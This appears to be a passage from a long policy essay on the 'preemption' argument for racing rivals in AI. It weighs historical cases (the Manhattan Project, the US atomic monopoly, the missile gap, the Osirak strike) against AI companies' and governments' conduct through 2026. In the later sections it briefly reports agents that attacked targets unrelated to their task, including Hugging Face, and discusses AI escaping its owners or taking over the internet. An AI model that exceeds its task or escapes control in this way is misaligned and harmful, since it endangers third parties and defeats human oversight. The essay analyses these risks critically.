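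Voting works better because rivals' biases oppose each other. Suppose the five factions vote on whether one of them should take control. The candidate overrates its own seizure by one standard deviation, and the other four underrate it by the same amount. The vote then approves a seizure worth −1 less than 1 percent of the time, but it rejects a seizure worth +1 about 32 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent if nobody were biased. Rivals who vote honestly would therefore tend to leave no one in control, which is a serious drawback only if someone needs to take control.

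This protection disappears if the voters share a bias. Five American companies may learn about China from the same officials and news reports, and even a short television interview may have shifted how viewers treated a Chinese opponent. Shared errors make it less likely that one company will act on a mistake the others don't make. But if all five had exactly the same error, with no bias on average, a majority vote would approve a step worth −1 as often as a single company would, 16 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent if their errors were independent.

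## Historical cases: the atomic bomb and preventive war

History provides some evidence of what governments, rather than volunteers in an experiment, do when they fear a rival. Four cases resemble the preemption argument: the race against a German atomic bomb, proposals to use America's atomic monopoly against the Soviet Union, the missile gap, and Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor. In each case people acted, or wanted to act, because they thought a worse rival would soon become more dangerous. Historians have since learned a lot about what those rivals were really doing and whether each policy ended when the reason for it did.

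### The German bomb

In 1939, Joseph Rotblat feared that someone else would put the idea of an atomic bomb into practice, and "the thought that I would do it did not occur", as The Independent quotes him in its obituary. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years, but in August 1939 he and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to support American work on it.

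In 1939, scientists had good grounds to fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. German scientists had been the first to split the uranium atom, Germany had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists, and Hitler was about to invade Poland. A Nazi monopoly on atomic weapons would have been so terrible that even a small chance of one could justify a large effort to build them first.

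*Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) calls the race to build the bomb before Germany a mistake, because the Germans dropped out early. They considered a crash programme in June 1942 and decided against it. Their experts thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and arms factories needed the workers and raw materials. Heisenberg also could not guarantee that a fission explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. The Americans achieved their first chain reaction six months after that decision, so they did most of the work on the bomb after Germany had given up.

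The Allies had no firm proof until late 1944 that Germany was far from building a bomb. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission (Europe)*, Manhattan Project director General Leslie Groves sent a team behind the advancing armies to learn how close Germany was to a weapon. Samuel Goudsmit, the team's chief scientist, later wrote that papers found in Strasbourg in November 1944 were "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons and lagged far behind even in reactor research. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes him as adding that this was eight months before the first American test. The project's leaders therefore had time to reconsider.

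Rotblat did reconsider. In *Rotblat Account*, an excerpt from a 1985 essay, he recalls Groves remarking at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Germany. In the biographical work *Joseph Rotblat*, he explains that he stayed on because he couldn't be sure the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut to the bomb. When he learned at the end of 1944 that they had abandoned their project, he resigned. Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds.

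Many of the other scientists had also joined because of Germany. They most often told Rotblat that they stayed because they were curious whether their calculations would prove correct. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed that the project should stop but feared damaging their careers. Rotblat considered all of these people a minority with a social conscience, and thought most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

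Security officials also kept his example from influencing others. They had compiled a dossier accusing him of spying, and although they conceded it was worthless, they insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. He agreed to say he was worried about his wife in Poland.

The scientists should have reconsidered whether to build the bomb after the news from Strasbourg. Without a German bomb to fear, their baseline was much better than they had thought, and they needed another reason to believe that the weapon would do more good than harm. Ending the war with Japan was such a reason, but it was not preemption, since Japan was not about to build a bomb. American officials were also starting to treat the Soviet Union as the rival. Rotblat wrote down Groves's remark four decades later and was unsure of the exact words, but other evidence also suggests this shift. According to the U.S. Army,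 the Alsos team entered a German town the night before Soviet troops were due to occupy it and removed a large stock of radium to keep it from them.

One reader of Belfield's essay accuses it of hindsight bias, arguing that the scientists had to consider that a murderous regime might get the bomb first. Belfield agrees that they were arguably right to begin. His criticism is more convincing for the later years, when accurate intelligence could have changed the decision but didn't once the Allies had it.

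The effects of the mistake are harder to judge. Belfield thinks the project plausibly brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, since a government at peace would have struggled to justify spending 0.4 percent of GDP a year on them, as the United States did at the peak. He suggests that international control might have been more likely to succeed if the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953. But if the Americans had waited, Stalin might have got the bomb first.

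### The American monopoly

Between 1945 and August 1949, only the United States had atomic weapons. This is the closest historical case to a country winning a race for a decisive technology, and several prominent people wanted the United States to use its advantage before losing it.

Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy or joined a world government. He expected that without a world government, a far worse war would eventually come, in which both sides had atomic bombs. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes three policies attributed to him: attacking the Soviets regardless of what they did, threatening them in the belief that they would probably give way, and threatening them in the belief that they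 probably would not.

Perkins finds that Russell never advocated the first, and that he publicly held the second from 1945 to 1947. In a 1947 speech, Russell called it "highly probable" that the Soviet government would yield, and said that if it did not, the war might be short enough to avoid "utter ruin". In May 1948, after the communist coup in Czechoslovakia, he still favoured the threat but wrote in a private letter that he did not think the Russians would yield without war.

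Perkins thinks the difference matters morally, because someone who expects a threat to succeed does not expect to cause a war. Another philosopher, Douglas Lackey, argued that it almost disappears when the threat demands that a state abandon its sovereignty. Perkins answers that Russell asked the Soviets to give up only their right to arm and make war, and would have let them keep their form of government. But a government surrounded by enemies might not find that reassuring. Russell said in 1959 that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". Anyone who wants to win a lead in AI and then offer the loser generous terms must also be prepared for the loser to refuse.

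John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory, apparently saw no need for an ultimatum. A 1957 obituary in Life magazine reported that he had asked in 1950 why the United States should bomb the Soviets tomorrow and not today.

*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) shows that some American officers held similar views. In a report he mainly wrote, General Orvil Anderson, who later ran the Air War College, argued that an enemy commits an act of war by building a force intended to destroy you, so destroying that force first is "defensive action and not aggression". In December 1947, a board that had evaluated atomic tests at Bikini recommended that the United States revise its idea of aggression so that it could strike before an enemy did. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that President Truman should consider the change and bracketed the relevant paragraphs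 so that he would notice them.

Truman never adopted preventive war. He wrote in his memoirs that the nation did not believe in aggression, and that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns that Truman was reading later ideas about deterrence back into these years, when planners thought mostly about how to win a war.

The planners' studies gave them practical reasons for caution. They expected the Soviets to avoid a major war for several years, but thought Soviet forces could easily overrun much of western Europe if one began. The Harmon Report of 1949 concluded that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry, but might unite the population and make it more willing to fight. Russell's hope for a short war was probably too optimistic.

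The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, far sooner than Washington had thought possible, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*. The test weakened the case for a strike, because the Soviets would soon be able to retaliate with atomic weapons, but calls for one continued. In August 1950 Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said that the country should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Anderson recommended a preventive war in an interview shortly afterwards, and the head of the Air Force removed him from his post. Time's *Background For War* reported that ordinary Americans went on talking about preventive war even after Truman had silenced his officials. Advocates could no longer argue for acting before the Soviets had the bomb, but they could reply that there was still some time to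 act because the Soviet arsenal was tiny.

Advocates of a democratic lead in AI can point out that the United States was the only country with the bomb for four years and did not use this enormous military advantage to dominate everyone else. Sceptics can reply that the advantage was never decisive, since it did not stop the Soviets from backing a coup in Prague, blockading Berlin or building their own bomb. The weaker the advantage was, the less American restraint shows about American virtue. Truman refused a war that his own planners doubted they could win without heavy losses. A government that could disarm its rival within days, as Aschenbrenner imagines, would face a much greater temptation to attack.

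### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced the first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile, and it launched the first satellite six weeks later. Many American officials came to fear a "missile gap", in which the Soviets would have enough missiles to destroy most American bombers on the ground and so prevent retaliation.

Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, reprint an internal CIA history that compares the official forecast of February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviets turned out to have:

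| | Actual launchers | Forecast by most agencies | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The forecast for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high. The United States had about forty missiles of its own around that time, so the gap was in America's favour.

Part of the error came from Soviet deception. Khrushchev claimed in February 1959 that his factories were mass-producing the missiles, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June. The first Soviet missile was too unwieldy to be a good weapon, and the Soviets had decided to deploy very few while they developed better ones. American analysts saw that testing continued and reasonably assumed that the missile would go into service.

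American analysts also struggled to interpret the lack of evidence for a large Soviet missile force. In April 1960 a working group finished reviewing about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only one, the test range. CIA analysts calculated that a force of 500 missiles might need as many as 500,000 construction workers, and they saw no sign of such a workforce. Most agencies began to lower their forecasts. The Air Force decided that American intelligence was missing the evidence, which meant that no failed search could count against the threat, and it raised its forecast to 700 missiles by mid-1963.

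The Air Force had an interest in this conclusion because a larger Soviet force would justify more American bombers and missiles. The Army and Navy made the lowest and most accurate forecasts, but they also had an interest, because they were competing with the Air Force for money. British analysts, who worked from much the same evidence, also made better forecasts of Soviet intercontinental missiles.

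Another reason for the error was that officials had already decided what the Soviets wanted. In the JFK Library panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the journalist Fred Kaplan describes an earlier "bomber gap" scare. American intelligence had forecast 500 Soviet bombers by 1961. When CIA economists showed that Soviet factories could not be building nearly that many, analysts concluded the Soviets must be building missiles instead, and the forecast stayed at 500. Kaplan says CIA analysts later hesitated to report very low numbers because almost everyone believed the Soviets were planning a first strike, which they could not do with so few missiles.

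The historian Timothy Naftali told the same panel that Russian records show no attempt to gain a first-strike capability. Soviet leaders feared an American attack. In late 1959 Khrushchev decided to cut military spending and invest in consumer goods, and he bluffed about missiles to hide his weakness. His bluff led the Americans to build more missiles, which gave him more to fear. Naftali added that the Soviets were meanwhile pressuring the West over Berlin, and that no president could safely assume they were bluffing without good evidence.

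That evidence arrived within about a year. The first successful spy satellite, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel working for the CIA and the British, called the missile gap a hoax. In September 1961 a panel of experts concluded that the Soviets had no more than 25 working launch pads, and the official estimate fell sharply. By then John F. Kennedy, who had campaigned on the gap, was president. On a tape from his presidency, his defence secretary blames the "myth" on patriotic but emotional people in the Pentagon, and Kennedy jokes that he helped spread it.

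Belfield points out that the United States did not slow its missile programme when the gap vanished. He thinks the scare brought the missile build-up forward by about five years. A defender of the programme could answer that the Soviets did build a large force later in the 1960s, as Penkovskiy had warned they would. But we can't tell how much of that force was a response to the American one.

Good information did not simply calm the rivalry, either. Bird and Bird credit the new estimate with exposing Khrushchev's deception as the Berlin crisis neared its peak. Belfield emphasises how Washington announced it. In October 1961, days after Khrushchev had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin, a senior official said in a speech that the United States was far ahead. Nine days later the Soviets tested the largest bomb ever exploded. Belfield suggests that the humiliation may also have contributed to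 the Cuban missile crisis the following year, though this is speculative.

### Israel's strike on Osirak

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli jets destroyed a French-built reactor at Osirak, near Baghdad, in less than two minutes. Israel attacked to stop Iraq from getting the bomb, a step the United States never took against the Soviet Union.

Israel was right that Saddam Hussein wanted a nuclear bomb. Reiter reports in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that in 1975 Saddam called the purchase of the reactor a first step towards an Arab atomic weapon, and that in 1979 he ordered his scientists to build a bomb. The dispute is about how quickly the reactor could have produced enough plutonium. A bomb requires at least five kilograms. The Israelis thought the reactor could make about eight kilograms a year, the French about four, and the Iraqis themselves about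 two. Shortly after Israel's strike on the reactor, researchers for the US Congress estimated that Iraq would most likely have needed 10 to 30 years to make enough for one warhead, even if it evaded every inspection.

Reiter thinks Iraq could not have evaded inspections at the Osirak reactor. Making enough plutonium for one weapon would have meant moving highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. French technicians worked there every day, and France could have cut off the fuel.

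He also argues that the strike made Saddam more determined. Saddam released Iraq's leading nuclear physicist from prison and told him to build a weapon in secret. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that the reactor was in ruins, while its scientists worked on enriching uranium elsewhere. By one estimate, they would have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995 if the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed had not stopped them.

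Defenders of the strike think it gained the time that made this possible. Jeremy Tamsett, whose defence Reiter considers the best, argues that the strike forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, a much harder route, and that Iraq therefore had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Reiter replies that Tamsett greatly overestimates how much plutonium the reactor could produce. He adds that Iraqi scientists had not solved several problems of bomb design by 1991, so they would probably have had no weapon by then even with plutonium.

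In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer uses newer Iraqi sources and finds that both sides are partly right. The strike forced Iraq to take a slower technical route, but it also triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. A decade later, despite great inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of having nuclear weapons. The finding that no weapons programme existed before the strike conflicts with Reiter's account of Saddam's order in 1979. Reiter relies partly on the memoirs of Iraqi scientists, and critics accuse one of them of exaggerating his experiences. In both accounts, though, Iraq tried much harder after the attack.

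Most of the dispute over the Osirak strike is about what would have happened without it. If inspectors and French technicians would have stopped Iraq from making plutonium at the reactor, the strike replaced a programme they could monitor with a secret one. If they would have failed, the strike may have prevented an Iraqi bomb. Iraq hid its later programme from inspectors for years, which is some reason to doubt that they would have succeeded at Osirak, but hiding a separate project is easier than diverting fuel in front of the people who run the reactor.

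American officials later credited the strike with keeping nuclear weapons out of the 1991 war, and by 2004 people were citing it in debates about bombing Iran. Reiter thinks later attacks have worse prospects because Iran, North Korea and Iraq itself learned to scatter and hide their facilities. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* similarly warns that strikes can drive a programme underground and leave the attacker with a false sense of security.

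### How far the cases apply to AI

These are only four cases, and they are among the best known because they make good cautionary tales. Readers of Belfield's essay criticised him for concentrating on two mistaken races and giving little attention to the opposite error of underestimating a rival. He accepts that his cases can't show which error is more common. American intelligence expected the Soviets to take about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but they took four years. In the 1970s the Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history after signing a treaty that banned it, partly because it wrongly believed that the United States was cheating too. The Soviets were therefore also racing an imaginary rival, but an American who warned at the time that they were secretly breaking the treaty would have been right.

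Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that attacks on nuclear facilities are also rare. We therefore can't estimate a success rate from Osirak. It shows only that an attack can go as planned and still leave the attacker facing a larger programme.

We also cannot rerun history with a different decision. No nuclear war followed Truman's restraint, which makes it look wise, but Kennedy later put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If he was right, Russell's fear of a much worse war later was reasonable, and the world was lucky. That does not vindicate Russell's remedy, because an ultimatum might have started a war in 1948, and the crisis itself came out of an arms race that American fears had accelerated.

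Satellites could settle the missile gap because launch sites are large and fixed. They can also photograph data centres, but they can't show how capable the AI models inside are, and one of Belfield's readers points out that claims of superiority are harder to check for software. On the other hand, AI companies sell their products and publish a good deal about them, so nobody in 2026 has to guess whether American and Chinese companies are building advanced AI, as Szilard had to guess whether Germany was building a bomb. A mistake like the missile gap would now more likely concern how close a rival is to some dangerous capability, or what it plans to do with it.

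A bomb also can't escape from its owners or help them design a better one. AI developers therefore have to consider whether anyone will control what they build, in addition to the question the Manhattan Project's scientists faced of who would control it. Because the American atomic monopoly did not reinforce itself, the United States lost it within four years, without having dominated anyone. If an intelligence explosion let the leader in AI pull further ahead every month, the short life of that monopoly and American restraint would offer little reassurance.

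## The record of AI companies and governments since 2015

The founders of AI companies mostly knew their rivals, unlike the scientists of the Manhattan Project, and they explained in emails, charters and essays why they thought someone else would handle AI worse. By 2026 some of them were ahead in developing it, so there is also some evidence of how they used their lead.

### Why the founders started new companies

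OpenAI's founders saw DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, as a political threat as well as a competitor. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

OpenAI's founders meant to avoid becoming the same kind of threat. In a message reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives*, Greg Brockman hoped to enter the field as a neutral group and make people think about "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". In an email from before the December 2015 launch, which OpenAI later published, Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. But the founders still came to fear one another, and by September 2017 Brockman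 and Ilya Sutskever were warning Musk that he could become a dictator. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports that Musk also wanted to be chief executive, and that the power struggle ended with Altman in the job.

Many of these emails became public through Musk's lawsuit, and OpenAI chose others to publish during the dispute, so they may not be a fair sample. But the founders wrote them privately and years earlier, so they are unlikely to have invented their fear of DeepMind for the public.

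In its 2018 charter, OpenAI tried to limit its own use of the preemption argument. It was worried that late-stage AGI development would become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions", so it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

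This promise reverses the usual reasoning by making a rival's progress a reason to stop. If two leading companies both made it and trusted each other, the one behind would join the one in front, which could then take more time. But OpenAI alone would decide whether a rival was value-aligned, and people who feel threatened tend to judge their rivals' motives harshly. A company also can't easily tell from outside whether a competitor has a better-than-even chance of succeeding. And in the same charter, OpenAI committed to staying at the cutting edge because it thought policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

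By autumn 2026 there was a plausible test of the promise in OpenAI's 2018 charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic with safety as its stated purpose, and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described it as winning the race. OpenAI kept competing. It could have argued that Anthropic was not close enough to AGI or not safe enough, but it had already published new principles in April that omitted the promise (Euronews, 2026). The 2018 charter was still on its website in June. Altman wrote in April that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only solution was to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. Sharing would address the fear of a single ruler, but unlike the charter's promise, it gives OpenAI a reason to keep building.

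Dario Amodei set out Anthropic's founding argument, which is subtler than "better us than them", in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He thinks the danger of AI depends heavily on how developers build it, so a careful company could lower the risk for everyone by publishing safety methods, attracting talented people and making competitors copy its good practices. He calls this a "race to the top", and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. His test is whether the total risk is lower than it would be without Anthropic.

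Amodei's main evidence comes from recruitment. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is a plausible anecdote from an interested party. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. He also objects that a company racing towards superintelligence leads others to race too, in addition to spreading any good practices. Amodei accepts that being ahead "accelerates the field". He says in a footnote that the race to the top works to some extent even for a company that isn't leading, which weakens the case for being first.

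A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) defended Anthropic by arguing that stopping alone is a mistake if AI has an 80 percent chance of going well when you build it quickly, but only 60 percent when a competitor does. But Anthropic adds the full 20 points only if it is certain to finish first. With a one-in-three chance of finishing first, it adds about 7 points. If its presence makes every company hurry, and this lowers everyone's chance of success by more than 7 points, Anthropic would do more good by stopping. Another commenter guessed that Amodei puts the danger below 1 percent if he gets there first. That figure would raise the threshold to about 13 points, so whether Anthropic should stop depends mostly on how much it trusts itself.

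Musk repeated the pattern in 2023. In March he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, and in July he launched xAI, which he presented as a way to build safer AI, as Reuters reported.

The founders therefore reasoned in similar ways about different threats. OpenAI's founders feared Google, and later one of their own. Amodei writes mostly about carelessness and authoritarian states. Each new company also added a competitor instead of replacing one. A defender of the founders can reply that Google has no monopoly on advanced AI, which is what Altman wanted in 2015. That is a success if the main danger was a single ruler, but the added competition did harm if the main danger was haste.

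### American dominance as Beijing sees it

Chinese officials describe American power over AI much as Americans describe China's. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". The next day China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation baseless. In a statement carried by the state news agency Xinhua, its spokesperson said the United States was pursuing technological hegemony and a monopoly on computing power, and wanted America alone to win rather than humanity to win together. The ministry added that American companies distil Chinese models too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. It also said China was willing to hold the AI talks that the two countries' leaders had agreed to.

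Three days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed slowing AI development while keeping advanced chips from China. He warned that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that fearmongering and "vicious competition" served nobody's interest, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Guo gave a longer answer a day later, reported by the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) in *事关AI风险，中方再回应：注意到美国业界人士的言论* (2026). He said that the faster AI develops, the more promptly countries need to improve their safeguards against losing control of it. He added that no single country or company could solve the problem, and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI.

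State media were blunter. A Global Times commentary, reposted by Beijing Daily (北京日报) as *瞄准中国AI！美国"科技右翼"端出冷战剧本* (2026), called Amodei's essay a Cold War script and accused him of wanting to choke off China's technology, widen the gap, and then negotiate a conditional joint slowdown. The summary is hostile but recognisable, since Amodei wants both export controls and coordination with China. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) added that he was protecting his company from competitors. Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) reports a better point from the Chinese researcher Liu Shaoshan, who argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company stops being an ordinary business and becomes "strategic infrastructure". A rival state then has a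 reason to treat it as a target.

These statements show a shared fear, but Chinese officials do not publicly conclude that China must take control before America does. They ask for open models, a role for the United Nations and an end to chip controls, all of which would help a country that is behind. This public position is weak evidence of China's real aims, since no government would announce a plan to dominate the world, but it is consistent with a trust dilemma. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the Associated Press that both countries want to make sure "the other side cannot establish a tech chokepoint over them". She also asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States was restricting China's access to computing power.

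Rivals are also easy to misread. Stan reported the Commerce Ministry's accusation of technological hegemony as a response to Amodei's essay, but Xinhua had published nearly the same words three days before the essay appeared.

### How far ahead the United States is

In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Amodei's company sells American models and he wants tighter export controls, so he has an interest in how people see the gap. But Epoch AI, a research group that does not sell models, similarly estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

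America's lead in computing power is much larger than its lead in models, but the most striking figures, on Huawei and Nvidia, come from an analysis that Anthropic cited in its policy paper of May 2026. The claims of a large lead in chips and a small lead in models may both be true, but both support the export controls Anthropic wants. The first suggests that the controls work, and the second suggests that America cannot relax them.

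China is ahead by some other measures, though these reflect popularity and price more than capability. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) reports that users downloaded Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, which anybody can download and modify, three billion times in six months. ABC News reports that Chinese models are also often cheaper than American ones.

American security agencies and companies claim that Chinese developers keep up partly by distilling American models. If they are right, the gap is not the result of two independent efforts, and Chinese progress would slow if American models stopped improving, since there would be less to copy. The distillation charge is therefore a good argument for better security, but it weakens the claim that China would progress just as fast if America held back.

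### Does China want a decisive advantage?

The preemption argument depends on a rival's intentions as well as its capabilities. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found little sign of a Chinese sprint towards AGI in 2025. Alibaba's plans for superintelligence have since made it harder to say that nobody in China is aiming for it. But a company can want superintelligence for commercial reasons, as American companies do, and Alibaba's plans don't show that the Chinese government intends to dominate other countries.

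The United States began to focus on a possible Chinese bid for AGI before there was much evidence of one. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how officials in 2021 and 2022 shifted from worrying about misuse of AI in general to worrying about China. They feared that an authoritarian state that reached AGI first would gain what it calls "unspecified advantages". The United States then tried both to reach AGI first and to slow China down, starting with sweeping chip controls in October 2022. It is hard to tell from outside whether China's investment since then in its own chips and models is a bid for supremacy or a response to the controls.

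Chinese companies' model releases are somewhat better evidence. A country planning to seize control with AI would have good reason to keep its strongest systems secret, but Chinese companies have released powerful models for anyone to download. This suggests that China is not currently making a serious bid for exclusive control, though that could change. Giving models away also helps companies that are behind, because it wins users and reduces the leader's profits. A Chinese company that took the lead might stop doing it.

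Chinese officials have also shown concern about losing control of AI. The authorities published a new version of their AI safety governance framework on 14 September 2026, and the head of the Ministry of State Security has called for faster progress on preventing AI security risks. That fear gives the government a selfish reason to accept limits, unless it believes it can manage the danger better than the Americans.

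### From a dropped pledge to pacing

Anthropic's conduct in 2026 is the best available record of how a leading company uses its lead. In February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that such commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. His argument applies the premise that restraint is useless to other companies as well as to China. The argument is fairly strong for a company that expects a less careful one to replace it, but dropping the commitments removed a promise that rivals might have relied on.

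By September, Amodei wanted everyone to slow down. His reasons were that AI was progressing drastically faster because it was helping to build its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, including the AI platform Hugging Face. He feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

He did not think he should have supported a pause in 2023, because models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently. He compared studying their dangers to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Researchers could learn much more from current models, so he now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of inconsistency, but it also means that restraint has become more useful just as the stakes of losing the race have risen.

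His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic adopted the first step alone and had begun working with evaluators by November. According to Karpf, Altman and Musk both responded favourably to the essay. Like Hassabis's January remark about a pause, their support suggests a trust dilemma, but it did not commit either of them to anything.

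The US government did some of what Amodei wanted. On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed under the Accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors could help companies trust one another's safety claims. But the Accord doesn't limit the speed of AI development, and Gan doesn't expect it to slow the race.

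The White House also took steps in September, around the time of a Chinese state visit, to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed it. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI system for an attack, which matters when each side fears being struck first. But it would not show either side how fast the other is developing AI, and a government that has lost control of a system may be reluctant to admit it.

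### What the six-week delay bought

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. Pretraining would start in January instead of November, or later if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to alignment and related projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

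Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. Amodei proposed that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, for any model with significantly greater capabilities.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated the median delay these measures would add before AI fully automates AI research and before it can do nearly all office work.

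| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 day wait for every improvement | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The six-week training delay gains much less time. In Lifland's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, though he thinks the real figure is slightly higher. A modest rule that applies to every new model can therefore gain more time than one conspicuous delay. All these figures are very uncertain.

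Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race this close. It is 12 to 23 percent of the US lead over China, which he puts at 6 to 12 months. If Lifland is right about the two or three days, the delay reduced the US lead far less, but it also left much less time for safety work. The transfer of 100 technical employees may matter more than the length of the delay.

One of StanislavKrym's readers wondered whether the delay was a sacrifice, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be moving its computers to the next stage of training anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake delay after such a public statement. Embedded evaluators should be able to settle the question, which is a good reason to have them.

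Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company had listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. We can't know how much of the rise was a response to the delay, and investors might have reacted worse to a longer one, but the rise is evidence against the idea that markets will not tolerate any slowdown. Anthropic had been progressing very quickly before it slowed down. ABC News also reports an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

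### Pause, pace or race

Amodei still rejects a full stop. He wrote in November that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", because AI has great benefits, and because he thinks it can be safe. Only the first reason is a preemption argument. If China turned out not to be trying to build powerful AI, Amodei would presumably still oppose a pause because of the benefits.

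The AI Futures Project accepts a version of the preemption argument but would act on it only as a last resort. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. He then wants it to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and the CCP seems determined to race regardless, he thinks American developers should resume, but as slowly as they can without losing, while trying to slow China down.

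Much of this disagreement is about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks a year or two would help greatly. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years, far longer than the American lead. For a rough estimate of how much time a lead provides, suppose the United States is nine months ahead, the middle of Amodei's range, and slows to half speed. If China continues at full speed, it catches up after 18 months, and American developers gain nine months for safety work. A different slowdown would change when China catches up but not the nine months gained. If the United States slows to half speed and export controls also cut China's speed by a quarter, China catches up after 36 months, and American developers gain 18.

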